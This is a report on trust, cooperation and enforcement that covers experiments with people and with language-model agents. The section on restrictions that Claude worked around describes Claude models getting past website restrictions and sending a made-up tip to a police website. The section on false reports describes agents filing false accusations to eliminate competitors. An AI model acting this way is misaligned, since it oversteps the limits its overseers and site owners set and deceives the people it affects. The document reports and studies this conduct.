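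The effect may become more harmful once the steering assistance is turned off. In a further experiment, Shirado and colleagues turned it off after five rounds. Crashes were possible again, but players did not give way significantly more often in the remaining five. With only 15 pairs and five rounds, the experiment cannot show how long this lasts. A follow-up paper, *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025), found that a more realistic setting made people communicate and reciprocate more, but steering assistance outweighed this benefit.

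The players were not asked to rely on a partner's promise, so these results concern reciprocity rather than trust. But if Yamagishi and colleagues are right that cooperation builds trust, drivers who never exchange favours have fewer chances to learn whom they can trust.

### Users, developers and regulators

Most people who use an AI system cannot check whether its developer followed safety rules, so they depend on a regulator. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) models this with evolutionary game theory, in which more successful strategies become more common. Users decide whether to trust and adopt an AI system, developers decide whether to make it safe, and regulators decide whether to enforce the rules.

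Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues use the same model with specific numbers in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025). The table gives the payoffs when users trust and enforcement is cheap. A regulator that catches an unsafe developer may receive a reward, R.

| Developer | Regulator | User gets | Developer gets | Regulator gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Safe | Doesn't enforce | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
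| Unsafe | Enforces | −0.4 | 2.5 | 3 + R |
| Unsafe | Doesn't enforce | −0.4 | 4 | 4 |

Without a reward, the regulator always does better by not enforcing. Developers then earn more by cutting corners on safety, and users who understand this should refuse the system, because they would lose 0.4 by using it. If an unsafe system is still somewhat useful, users adopt it anyway, so a high adoption rate is poor evidence of whether the rules work.

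A reward above 1 gives the regulator a reason to act against unsafe developers, but not to keep checking once all developers are safe. The result is a mixture in which, with a reward of 3, the payoffs balance when regulators enforce a third of the time and a fifth of developers are unsafe. Users then gain about 3.1 on average by trusting, so trust can persist despite some violations and inconsistent enforcement.

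*Trust AI Regulation?* also considers users who can see a regulator's record and trust AI systems only if it enforces the rules. A lenient regulator now gets nothing, because nobody adopts the product, while one that enforces gets 3.5 if developers are safe. The regulator therefore has a reason to enforce, developers have a reason to comply, and users can trust them. However, this works only if enforcement costs less than the regulator gains from adoption. When Buscemi and colleagues raise the cost from 0.5 to 5, a regulator that enforces gets −1 even if developers are safe, so it does better by being lenient.

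Buscemi and colleagues had language models play users, developers and regulators. In one-off games, users that trusted conditionally led to more trust, enforcement and safe development when all the players were GPT-4o, but to little trust when they were Mistral Large. They conclude that, across their games, conditional trust tended to make developers and regulators behave worse, contrary to the original model. This is weak evidence about human users and regulators, especially since two language models given the same payoffs produced different results.

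In all these models, trust is a yes-or-no decision to adopt a system. *Trust or Check?* (2026) instead defines it as checking a system less often, much as Chen did for agents in the escape game. It concludes that developers will have a reason to behave well, and users will trust them to the right degree, only if checking takes little effort. Otherwise, AI companies can gradually shift more risk onto their users.

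### The file that asks crawlers to stay away

Website owners have relied on an unenforced norm for machines since 1994, when the software engineer Martijn Koster proposed a file called robots.txt. The file lists the parts of a site that crawlers, programs that download web pages automatically, should leave alone. A crawler is supposed to read the file first, but the website will usually send the forbidden pages to a crawler that requests them. Koster made clear in the original proposal that nobody enforced the norm.

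The Internet Engineering Task Force turned the proposal into a formal standard, RFC 9309, in 2022. This settled how crawlers should interpret the file but did not make its rules any more enforceable. According to the standard, the rules are not a form of access authorization, and site owners who need security should use other measures.

Compliance appears to have worsened as AI companies began collecting more text. TollBit, a company that helps websites charge AI crawlers, reported that the share of AI bot requests ignoring robots.txt rules rose from 3.3% in the last quarter of 2024 to about 13% in the second quarter of 2025. TollBit benefits if website owners worry about crawlers, and its customers may not be typical. Even by its figures, most requests at that time followed the rules.

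Website owners at first responded by using robots.txt more. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) examined about 14,000 web domains whose text often goes into training data. Within a year, owners had used robots.txt to close off about 5% of all the text in one large collection, and over 28% of the text from its most important and best-maintained sources. This suggests that they had not lost all confidence in the norm.

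They have since added stronger measures. In July 2025, Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers and introduced a system for charging them per visit. Several publishers also sued. In *Ziff Davis v. OpenAI*, the publisher argued that OpenAI had unlawfully bypassed a technical barrier by ignoring robots.txt. A federal judge in New York dismissed that claim in December 2025, comparing the file to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass. The publisher's main copyright claims did not depend on this point.

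Lost revenue, as well as lost trust, could explain the move. Search engines traditionally copied pages but sent visitors in return, whereas an AI system may answer the user's question itself. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to Google results pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. A site owner can lose revenue this way even if every crawler obeys robots.txt.

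Lost revenue is probably the main reason website owners want to block AI crawlers or charge them. If distrust were the main reason, owners would mostly block crawlers known to break the rules, but default blocking and charges per visit also apply to crawlers with a clean record. An owner who accepts payment is also evidently willing to deal with them. Violations better explain why owners use a barrier instead of a polite request. This is an inference from what owners did, since none of these figures measures their trust.

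### Restrictions that Claude worked around

AI agents can now also fill in forms and send messages on websites, so an agent that breaks a rule can do more than copy a page. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes cases in which Claude models acted on real websites in ways nobody had intended, during testing or internal use at the company. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. When Claude met a restriction, it usually found a way around it when it should have stopped.

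In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a made-up tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little direct harm. But as *Fortune* and *The Business Times* reported in October, the police called it unacceptable that two months had passed before anyone detected and reported the incident.

That complaint is about detection, since the police could not have treated the tip as an AI agent's mistake without knowing that an agent had sent it. People who run such websites are in a worse position than the players in the experiments, who knew whether they were dealing with a machine and could see what it had done.

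Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, so outsiders learned about the violations and a consequence at the same time. By the reasoning about the garden, this should damage trust less than violations that everyone sees and nobody acts on. But Anthropic investigated its own model and chose the response. A website owner who doubts that other developers would do the same has little reason to feel reassured about those developers' agents.

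## How sanctions sustain cooperation and who pays for them

When Claude worked around websites' restrictions, Anthropic alone decided the consequences. Website owners could trust other people's agents more if developers regularly lost more than they gained when their agents broke a site's rules.

### How large a penalty has to be

Call the gain from a violation g, the size of the penalty F, and the probability that a violator receives it q. A party that cares only about its own payoff, and neither likes nor dislikes risk, will follow the rule if

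q × F ≥ g.

With a gain of 10 and a 20% chance of being penalized, the penalty F has to be at least 10 / 0.2 = 50. A penalty of 40 costs the violator only 8 on average, so breaking the rule is still worth 2. Groups often can't make a penalty as large as they like. If the garden association can fine a household no more than 25, it has to catch at least 40% of violators.

The violator's own estimate of q is what matters. Fudenberg and Pathak's *Unobserved punishment supports cooperation* reports an experiment in which players learned only at the end of the session whether anyone had punished them. They kept contributing, perhaps because they correctly expected others to punish free riders.

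A large enough penalty also makes trusting more worthwhile. In the earlier example, trusting gained 10 if the other party behaved well and lost 30 otherwise, so it was worthwhile only if the probability of good behaviour was above 0.75. Suppose 60% of members always keep their word, and the rest cheat whenever they expect to gain from it. Without a penalty, someone who trusts a random member loses 6 on average. If the expected penalty matches the gain from cheating, everyone keeps their word and trusting gains 10.

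In this simple model, a penalty of 40 doesn't change anyone's behaviour, but a penalty of 50 makes everyone cooperate. Real people differ in what they stand to gain and in how likely they think a penalty is, so cooperation would increase more gradually as the penalty rose.

The improvement from 60% to 100% is assurance, so a member who deals with the same people where the penalty doesn't apply should expect 60% again. Enforcement also makes it harder to find out who is trustworthy, because everyone now behaves alike.

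Even so, sanctions don't simply replace trust. Balliet and Van Lange (2013) reviewed 83 studies with 7,361 participants in 18 societies and found that punishment raised cooperation more in societies with high trust. This may be because people in these societies can count on each other to punish free riders. When members must impose the penalties themselves, q depends on how many are willing to.

### Players who pay to punish

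Many people are willing to punish others, even at a cost to themselves. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, had 112 students play the public goods game in groups of four. Each student received 20 tokens per round, and each token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to every group member. They played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, in an order that varied between sessions.

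In the rounds with punishment, players saw what each of the others had contributed and could assign them points. Each point took away a tenth of the target's earnings for that round. One point cost the punisher one token and two cost two, but the price then rose faster, reaching 30 tokens for ten points. Some students stayed in the same group, while others changed groups at random every round. Nobody could build a reputation, because players were anonymous and the screen listed them in a new order each time.

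| Average contribution (out of 20) | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Changing groups, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Changing groups, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Fixed groups, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Fixed groups, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Among players in fixed groups, 82.5% contributed everything in the last round with punishment, and 53% contributed nothing in the last round without it. Contributions jumped as soon as punishment became possible and dropped as soon as it ended, so the threat of punishment caused much of the effect.

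The extra information about individual contributions probably doesn't explain the result. Fehr and Gächter ran two more sessions without punishment in which players could see what each person gave, and contributions were no higher.

The penalties easily met the deterrence condition. If three players give everything and the fourth gives nothing, the free rider earns 44 tokens, 12 more than by also giving everything. In fixed groups, players who gave 14–20 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average. At that rate, the free rider would lose about 30 tokens to gain 12. Punishing would cost the other three players two to four tokens each if they shared it about equally.

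A selfish player would never pay to punish a free rider, least of all in a changing group, where the benefits of reforming the free rider go to strangers. Fehr and Gächter think people do it out of anger. They asked 33 other people to imagine meeting someone who had given 2 tokens when the rest of the group had given 14 to 18. On a scale from 1 to 7, their anger averaged 5.7. When the others had given only 3 to 7 tokens, it averaged 3.8. People who imagined being the free rider in the more generous group expected even more anger, averaging 6.3. This expectation helps make the threat of punishment credible, since potential free riders do not assume that others will punish only when they gain from it.

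Sigmund's *Punish or perish?* (2007) reviews a follow-up experiment, published by Fehr and Gächter in 2002, in which players never met the same person twice. Contributions again fell over six rounds without punishment and rose over six rounds with it.

In the original experiment, groups earned roughly 40% less in the first round with punishment than in the first round without it. Fixed groups earned more with punishment from the fourth round on, and changing groups only from the ninth. By the last round, the gain was about 20% in fixed groups and 10% in changing ones. Engelmann and Nikiforakis note that earnings are often lower in experiments with punishment but tend to rise over time, and that in one 50-round experiment, punishment increased both cooperation and earnings. A group that will soon break up may therefore be better off without punishment.

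People may match punishment to the offense less carefully outside the laboratory. *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations* reports a field experiment in which people did not punish severe violations more than milder ones, whether by confronting the violator or by refusing to help. If larger violations bring larger gains but not larger expected penalties, informal punishment may deter only small violations.

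### Moving to the group that can punish

Fehr and Gächter decided when their players could punish, but Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) let their 84 participants choose. *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) describes and replicates that experiment.

Twelve people played 30 rounds together. Each round, they chose between a group whose members could reward and punish each other and a group whose members could not. They then decided how much of their 20 units to contribute to their own group's project. Afterwards, everyone received another 20 units, which members of the group with sanctions could spend to reward or punish each other. Each unit spent added one unit to another member's earnings or took away three.

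| Gürerk and colleagues' results | With sanctions | Without sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Players choosing the group, first round | 37% | 63% |
| Players choosing the group, last round | 93% | 7% |
| Average contribution, last round | 19.3 | 3.2 |
| Average earnings, first round | 39.2 | 44.3 |
| Average earnings, last round | 51.4 | 41.9 |

Players saw the average results of both groups. Most started in the group where nobody could punish them, and at first they earned more there. They moved to the group with sanctions as contributions in the first group collapsed and earnings in the second approached the maximum of 52.

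Lo Iacono and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European cities. In five cities, the results met all the team's criteria for a successful replication. The group with sanctions did not earn significantly more in Oxford or Warsaw, and only 64% of players in Oxford chose sanctions in the last round. Unlike in the original experiment, at least a small majority in every city chose sanctions from the start.

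The gap in contributions overstates the effect of sanctions alone, because the few players who stayed in the group without sanctions may have been the most determined free riders. The experiment is better evidence that people who have experienced both arrangements usually come to prefer enforcement. It measured choices and contributions, not motives, and players may have moved because they expected the threat of sanctions to make others contribute, which is assurance rather than trust.

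### Leaving the punishing to others

Only about a fifth of the high contributors in the group with sanctions punished low contributors. The rest were second-order free riders, who cooperate and benefit from punishment but leave its cost to others.

Suppose a member of a group gains 10 points by breaking a rule, and each other member can spend 1 point to take 3 from the violator. If five members do so, the violator loses 15 points, which is more than breaking the rule gained. Each of the five can correctly reason that the other four are enough, since they would still take 12. But if two of them hold back for this reason, the violator loses only 9 and ends up 1 point ahead.

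Sigmund describes how the same thing can happen slowly in a whole population. While everyone contributes, nobody has to punish, so members who are willing to punish do only as well as those who aren't. Whenever a violator appears, the unwilling members avoid the burden of punishing, so they gradually become more common, until too few punishers remain to stop free riders from taking over. It is then hard for punishers to come back, because a few of them among many free riders would have to punish almost everybody.

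The problem is smaller when punishers give up little. During the British miners' strike of 1984, strikers shut strike-breakers out of football teams, bands and choirs, according to an account that Fehr and Gächter cite. Refusing somebody's company is a smaller sacrifice than paying to fine them, although it still takes some effort and may end a friendship.

**Punishing people who don't punish.** In 1986, the political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed that groups can protect a norm with a metanorm, a rule that members must punish violators. In his computer simulation, members lost 2 points for punishing someone and 9 for being punished. A member who ignored a violation therefore saved 2 points but risked losing 9. By the deterrence condition, bystanders did better on average to punish violators if the chance of being punished for not doing so was above 2/9, or about 22%.

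*The evolution of metanorms* replicated the simulation and generally supported the original results. But a metanorm also needs someone to enforce it, and members save money if they punish violators but ignore silent bystanders. Sigmund points out that adding further levels of punishment doesn't solve this, because each level needs its own enforcers, and that experiments had found no evidence of people punishing non-punishers. Metanorms are also hard to enforce in practice, because a resident who sees three neighbours walk past a non-payer can't tell whether one of them complained the evening before. Language models may behave differently, since Anagnou and Salge cite a simulation in which the models reportedly enforced metanorms.

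**Paying for a common authority.** In a 1986 experiment by the psychologist Toshio Yamagishi, Japanese players could pay into a shared system that penalised people who did not cooperate, so no individual had to confront anyone. Yamagishi later repeated the experiment with 48 groups of four Americans, and the main findings held. The Americans trusted others more than the Japanese players had, and cooperated more when there were no sanctions. Yamagishi had expected the two nationalities to pay different amounts for the sanctioning system, but they did not, so lower trust doesn't always make people spend more on enforcement.

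A common fund can make free riding more manageable, but it doesn't remove it, because a household can refuse to pay for a warden just as it can refuse to pay its dues. If 50 households each pay 2 a year, the warden has a budget of 100, and one person can collect both the fee and the dues and penalise anyone who owes either. However, the households pay for the warden even in years when nobody breaks a rule, whereas members who punish each other pay only when they punish someone.

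A vote can bind everyone to share the cost of enforcement. When members punish individually, each can save money by leaving it to the rest, but a member who votes against a shared fee saves nothing if the others approve it. Voting therefore makes it easier for people who want enforcement to support it openly. Votes can also raise members' expectations of each other, as they did in Tyran and Feld's experiment.

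Punishers may also become established more easily when participation is voluntary. Sigmund discusses models in which people can stay out of the joint project. Free riders sometimes take over, but the project then becomes unattractive and most people leave. Cooperation and punishment can start again among the few who remain.

### Language-model agents that can reward and punish

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave language-model agents the same choice that Gürerk and colleagues had given people. In each game, seven agents running on the same model played 15 rounds. They could not talk to each other and were given no goal. Some of the models were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

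The table counts an agent as a free rider if it contributed 5 tokens or fewer out of 20.

| Model | Average contribution | Chose sanctions | Free riders | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 0.88 |
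| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 |

The reasoning models (the last five rows) contributed less than the others. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning doesn't necessarily lead to cooperation. o1-mini's explanation for one choice was that the group without sanctions had no way to enforce cooperation, so contributing nothing would earn it the most. This reasoning is correct under the rules of the game, and the deterrence condition is based on the same calculation.

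But o3-mini with medium reasoning always chose the group with sanctions and never free-rode. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini with high reasoning each come from a single run. The experiment took place between January and March 2025, so all the models are old by now, and the results are weak evidence about whether current reasoning models free-ride.

Every model used rewards more than punishments, whereas the people in the original experiment punished 1.66 times for each reward. Rewards can work in principle. In a group of seven, a player who contributes all 20 tokens gets back only 4.6 of them and so loses 15.4. The other six members could offset this loss by giving the contributor 3 tokens each, or make free riding unprofitable by spending 1 token each on punishment. Punishment takes fewer tokens, and none once everybody contributes, while the rewards have to continue every round.

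GPT-4o agents hardly ever punished, yet none of them free-rode. A tendency to cooperate learned in training seems a more likely explanation than fear of penalties. Every agent in a group ran on the same model, so these groups never faced an outsider who exploited them.

Agents can also overuse a shared resource without intending to exploit each other. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) reports that agents sharing a renewable energy resource took so much that they harmed themselves. The design excluded uncertainty about how much was left and differences between users, both of which make people overuse resources. The study attributes the overuse to a mismatch in time horizons rather than rational self-interest. If so, a fine might help by bringing the consequences forward, but explaining them might also help, as it did in the software projects.

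Explanations do little against an agent that doesn't care about the group. In *Restitution Over Deterrence*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, agents that normally cooperated shared a simulated fishery with one greedy outsider. The fish stock fell to zero within two or three rounds despite social pressure. When a majority could vote to immediately return the outsider's catch to the water, results improved by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four families of models. Expelling the outsider or returning the catch later worked less well.

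Returning the catch is a weak penalty under the deterrence condition. It takes away exactly what the violator gained, so a violator with an 80% chance of losing a catch of 10 loses only 8 on average, and a selfish agent would keep overfishing. But restoring the fish matters more for the fishery than reforming the outsider. Restitution undoes the damage even if the outsider never changes, while expulsion doesn't put back what they have already taken. Speed may have mattered because the stock could collapse before a delayed return.

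Agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 partly restrained the outsider through conversation alone. This depends on the agents being able to persuade and the outsider responding to persuasion. An agent sharing a resource with unfamiliar agents can't count on either, but it can check in advance whether a majority has the power to take back an excessive catch.

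## When enforcement is abused or lowers trust

People and AI agents sometimes turn enforcement against members who follow the rules. For example, a majority with the power to take back an excessive catch can also vote to take a fair one. Enforcement can also lower trust even when nobody abuses it, because people who obey under the threat of a fine give others little reason to expect them to behave well without that threat.

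### Punishing those who contribute

Most early experiments in which punishment raised cooperation took place in the United States and Western Europe. For *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thoni and Gachter (2008) ran the same public goods game with 1,120 students in 16 cities around the world. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. In the rounds with punishment, players could spend one token to deduct three from another member.

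Players in all the cities punished people who gave less than they did. In some cities, they punished people who gave the same amount or more just as harshly. Herrmann and colleagues call this antisocial punishment. It was rarest in Boston and most common in Muscat. The table shows average contributions out of 20 in nine of the cities.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
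| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities and made no statistically significant difference in the other five. Students in Muscat gave slightly more than students in Boston when nobody could punish, so a general unwillingness to cooperate doesn't explain why the Muscat students gave so much less when punishment was allowed.

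Revenge probably explains some of the antisocial punishment. Players did not know who had punished them, but high contributors were the obvious suspects, and players punished them more after being punished themselves. Antisocial punishment also made ordinary punishment less effective. In cities with more antisocial punishment, free riders raised their contributions less after being punished, perhaps because they expected to be punished for giving more too.

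Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries with a weak rule of law, and in countries where people more readily excused tax evasion or fare dodging. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that informal punishment works best alongside good courts and police, and is a poor replacement for them. These patterns are correlations across 16 groups of students, so other differences between the countries could explain them. The experiment also measured contributions rather than trust.

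### False reports among AI agents

AI agents can abuse enforcement by making false accusations. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, let language-model agents report each other for breaking rules in three simulated settings:

- **Marketing.** Agents post advertisements and compete for the votes of simulated users. The rules prohibit deceptive claims, among other things.
- **Chatbots.** Two agents answer the same request, and the one whose answer more simulated users prefer earns a point. The rules prohibit harmful content and violations of privacy.
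- **Fishing.** Agents share a lake, and the fish stock can collapse if they catch too much. The rules require sustainable fishing and honest reporting.

Half of the agents were well behaved and half were badly behaved. In the main version, Ye and Steinhardt trained the bad agents on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three settings, and the good agents on good advice and secure code. In other versions, they instead told the bad agents to win at all costs, sometimes adding hints or instructions to misuse the reports.

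At first, a single report removed an agent for the rest of the 15 rounds. In the marketing and chatbot settings, the bad agents filed a much larger share of false reports than the good ones, and the system removed compliant agents nearly as fast as violators. Some bad agents wrote in their reasoning that they could use reports to eliminate competitors, although nobody had trained them to do this.

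The same agents' reports were mostly accurate in the fishing setting. Ye and Steinhardt think this is because an advertiser gains when any competitor is removed, whereas a fisher gains most when those who overfish are removed. But agents told to win at all costs filed so many false reports about other fishers that most agents were removed within three rounds.

### Making false reports costly

One improvement is to check reports before acting on them. Ye and Steinhardt had a small language model review the accused agent's recent actions and remove the agent only if it found a clear violation. But a bad agent could still file false reports without penalty, so they also tried removing any agent whose report the model rejected.

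Their other approach was to keep a reliability score for each agent. An agent with v accurate reports and f false ones scores

(2 + v) / (3 + v + f).

A new agent therefore starts with a score of 2/3. The system adds up the scores of everyone who has reported an agent, and checks that agent once the total reaches 2/3. One report from a new agent is enough to trigger a check, but a report from an unreliable agent needs support from others.

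Under this formula, an agent can hide false reports among accurate ones. With ten of each, it still scores 12/23, or 0.52. Ye and Steinhardt therefore made each additional false report count for more than the last. If the first counts as 3, the second as 6, and so on, ten false reports count as 165, and the agent's score falls to 12/178, or 0.07. An honest agent with ten accurate reports and one mistake would still score 12/16, or 0.75.

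The table shows how well each system distinguished violators from compliant agents when the bad agents were the specially trained ones. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random. A score of 2 roughly means that the system removed violators at twice the rate of compliant agents.

| How the system handled reports | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove every reported agent | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
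| Check every report | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Check, and remove false reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Reliability score | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Reliability score with growing penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

The best system caught the same share of violators as removing every reported agent, while removing half the share of compliant agents. But a score of 2.76 means that compliant agents in the marketing setting were still removed at over a third of the rate of violators.

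No system was best everywhere. Removing false reporters worked very well against agents explicitly told to abuse the reports, because they soon revealed themselves. In the chatbot setting, it scored 6.83 against these agents, while growing penalties scored 1.83. But against the specially trained agents in the same setting, it did worse than chance, because good agents and the checking model both make mistakes. Growing penalties came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent, so they are the safer choice when the kind of abuse is unknown.

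The simulations are simpler than real platforms. Every agent belonged to either a good group or a bad one, and the bad agents did not try to deceive the checking model. Ye and Steinhardt counted removals but did not measure whether agents trusted each other or the system.

### Fines that make people less trustworthy

A fine can backfire even when nobody uses it against an innocent person. In *Detrimental effects of sanctions on human altruism*, Fehr and Rockenbach (2003) had people play a trust game in which trustors said how much they wanted back. In one version, trustors could also threaten to fine the trustee 4 units for returning less. This was a weak deterrent, because a trustee who received 30 units could keep them all and lose only 4.

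| | No fine available | Trustor threatened a fine | Trustor chose not to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 24 | 30 | 15 |
| Amount sent (out of 10) | 6.5 | 6.8 | 8.7 |
| Share of the tripled amount returned | 41% | 30% | 48% |
| Trustor's final earnings | 11.3 | 9.2 | 13.8 |

Trustors who threatened a fine ended with less than the 10 units they started with. They also sent less than trustors who made no threat, but after adjusting for this and for the amount they wanted back, Fehr and Rockenbach estimated that the threat cost them about 4.6 units.

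Much of the contrast comes from the goodwill that trustors earned by choosing not to threaten a fine. Across the two groups where a fine was available, trustees returned about 36% of the money, not far below the 41% they returned when none was available.

The threat did most damage when trustors were greedy. It made no statistically significant difference when they asked for no more than an equal split. When trustors asked for more, trustees returned 22% with the threat and 60% without it. These figures measure trustworthiness, and a trustor who foresaw them would have good reason to trust less after making a greedy threat.

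*A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports a similar problem outside the laboratory. When Israeli day-care centres began to fine parents for collecting their children late, parents came late twice as often. The centres dropped the fine after 12 weeks, but the lateness continued. Parents may have felt obliged not to keep the teachers waiting until the fine turned lateness into something they could buy. Or they may have feared a worse reaction until they learned from the fine how little was at stake. The data fit both explanations, but the study measured punctuality, not trust.

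People can also resent being controlled. In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Kosfeld and Falk, 2006), one player could require a minimum performance from another. Most people did less when a minimum was imposed, and most of those who reacted badly said they saw it as a sign of distrust. However, *Hidden Costs of Control* (Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer, 2010) repeated the experiment three times with 364 people in total and largely contradicted the original results, finding mostly small negative reactions to the minimum. The effect also seems to disappear when the same minimum applies to both sides, so how people interpret a control may matter more than the restriction itself.

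### Why moderate enforcement can be the worst kind

Bohnet, Frey and Huck (2001) argue in *More Order with Less Law* that moderate enforcement can be worse than almost none.

In their game, a client decides whether to offer a contractor a contract. Without a contract, each gets $0.50. If the contractor keeps the contract, each gets $1.50. If the contractor breaks it, there is some chance that a court will intervene. If it does, the client still gets $1.50 and the contractor gets $1.20. If it doesn't, the client gets $0.20 and the contractor gets $2.50. The table shows the average payoffs when the contractor breaks the contract.

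| Chance that the court intervenes | Contractor gets | Client gets |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2.37 | $0.33 |
| 50% | $1.85 | $0.85 |
| 90% | $1.33 | $1.37 |

At 90%, contractors earn less by cheating than the $1.50 they get for keeping the contract. At 10%, they gain by cheating, but a client who deals with a cheat gets less than $0.50, so clients have to choose carefully and honest contractors get more work.

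When the court has a 50% chance of intervening, contractors still gain by cheating, but clients do better to offer a contract even to someone they know will break it. Clients then have no reason to be selective, so cheats earn more than honest contractors. Bohnet and colleagues assume that people gradually adopt whatever attitudes earn the most, so they predict that honesty will decline. With these payoffs, they predict a decline whenever the chance of intervention is between 23% and 77%.

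They tested this with 154 students over nine rounds. The level of enforcement varied between groups in the first three rounds and was 10% for everyone after that. The table combines the five groups in which partners changed at random.

| Enforcement in rounds 1–3 | Contracts offered, rounds 1–3 | Contracts kept, rounds 1–3 | Contracts offered, rounds 4–9 | Contracts kept, rounds 4–9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
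| 10% | 51% | 51% | 57% | 72% |
| 50% | 93% | 32% | 39% | 59% |
| 90% | 100% | 86% | 62% | 52% |

Clients under moderate enforcement offered contracts almost every time, although contractors broke about two thirds of them. The clients had assurance because they could rely on the court. When enforcement fell to 10% and they had to rely on the contractors' honesty, they offered fewer contracts than anyone else.

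The evidence that moderate enforcement made contractors less honest is weaker. Bohnet and colleagues found support for this effect in a statistical analysis of each group's history. But contractors with a history of strict enforcement, which should have been harmless, later honored the smallest share of contracts. And of the two groups with a history of moderate enforcement, one honored 32% of its contracts in the last six rounds and the other honored 88%.

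### Trust after a sanction is removed

*Undermining trust and cooperation* (Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues, 2006) reports three experiments in which a sanction for not cooperating was removed. People who had experienced the sanction then trusted their group less than people who had never had one. The sanction had therefore left trust lower than if it had never existed.

The explanation rests on how people interpret good behaviour. Suppose you think that 60% of members are honest and always cooperate, and that the others cooperate 30% of the time when there is no penalty. If a member then cooperates without a penalty, the probability that this member is honest rises from 60% to

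0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.83.

Suppose you are 60% confident that someone is trustworthy. If a penalty makes everyone cooperate, seeing that person cooperate leaves your estimate at 60%. A sanction can therefore stop people from discovering that others are trustworthy.

This can't be the whole explanation, however, because Mulder's participants did not learn what the others in their group had done, so even those without a sanction had no good behaviour to learn from. Those with a sanction must have drawn a conclusion from the sanction itself, perhaps that others act out of self-interest and need to be forced. Citizens in van der Weele's model similarly infer from a heavy penalty that there are many egoists. Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues (2005), in *The effect of feedback on support for a sanctioning system*, also found that people with a sanctioning system were more pessimistic about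 what their group could achieve. They suggest that introducing a sanction can create the need for one.

Chen, Pillutla and Yao (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Cooperation Inducing and Maintaining Mechanisms in Public Goods Dilemmas*, ran two experiments in which people saw what others contributed. In the first, groups in Hong Kong played five rounds with a reward or a penalty, then five without. After it was removed, they contributed 3.9 points out of 10, compared with 5.3 in groups that had never had either.

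In the second experiment, with students in the United States, groups contributed about as much after sanctions ended as groups that had never had them. But trust, on a scale from 1 to 7, averaged 2.98 after the rounds with sanctions and 3.34 in groups without them. It was highest, at 3.72, in groups whose supervisor had instead sent an email about the importance of working together. The statistical test compared the groups with sanctions to the other two kinds of group combined, so the difference between 2.98 and 3.34 is less certain on its own.

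In a preregistered study of 200 people in Japan, Mizuno and Shimizu (2023) tested whether cooperation falls after a penalty ends to below the level of groups that never had one. Groups contributed 7.7 points out of 20 after the penalty ended, compared with 5.7 in groups that had never had one. This difference was in the opposite direction to the prediction and was not statistically significant. Mizuno and Shimizu note that earlier studies agree that punishment erodes trust, but mostly did not find that cooperation fell below the level of groups without punishment. People may become more suspicious but also learn from the penalty that free riding is unacceptable, so the two effects could cancel out.

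When an authority ends a sanction, the reason it gives can also affect trust and cooperation. Posten, Uğurlar and colleagues (2025), in *Maintaining cooperation through vertical communication of trust when removing sanctions*, ran public goods experiments with 2,823 people. Some participants read that the researchers were removing the sanction because they trusted most people to contribute enough. These participants trusted each other more than those who got no explanation, and in the main experiments they contributed about 25% more on average.

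People who were told that the researchers did *not* trust them contributed no less than people who were told nothing. People therefore seem to expect others to stop cooperating when a sanction ends, unless someone gives them a reason to think otherwise.

### What separates helpful from harmful enforcement

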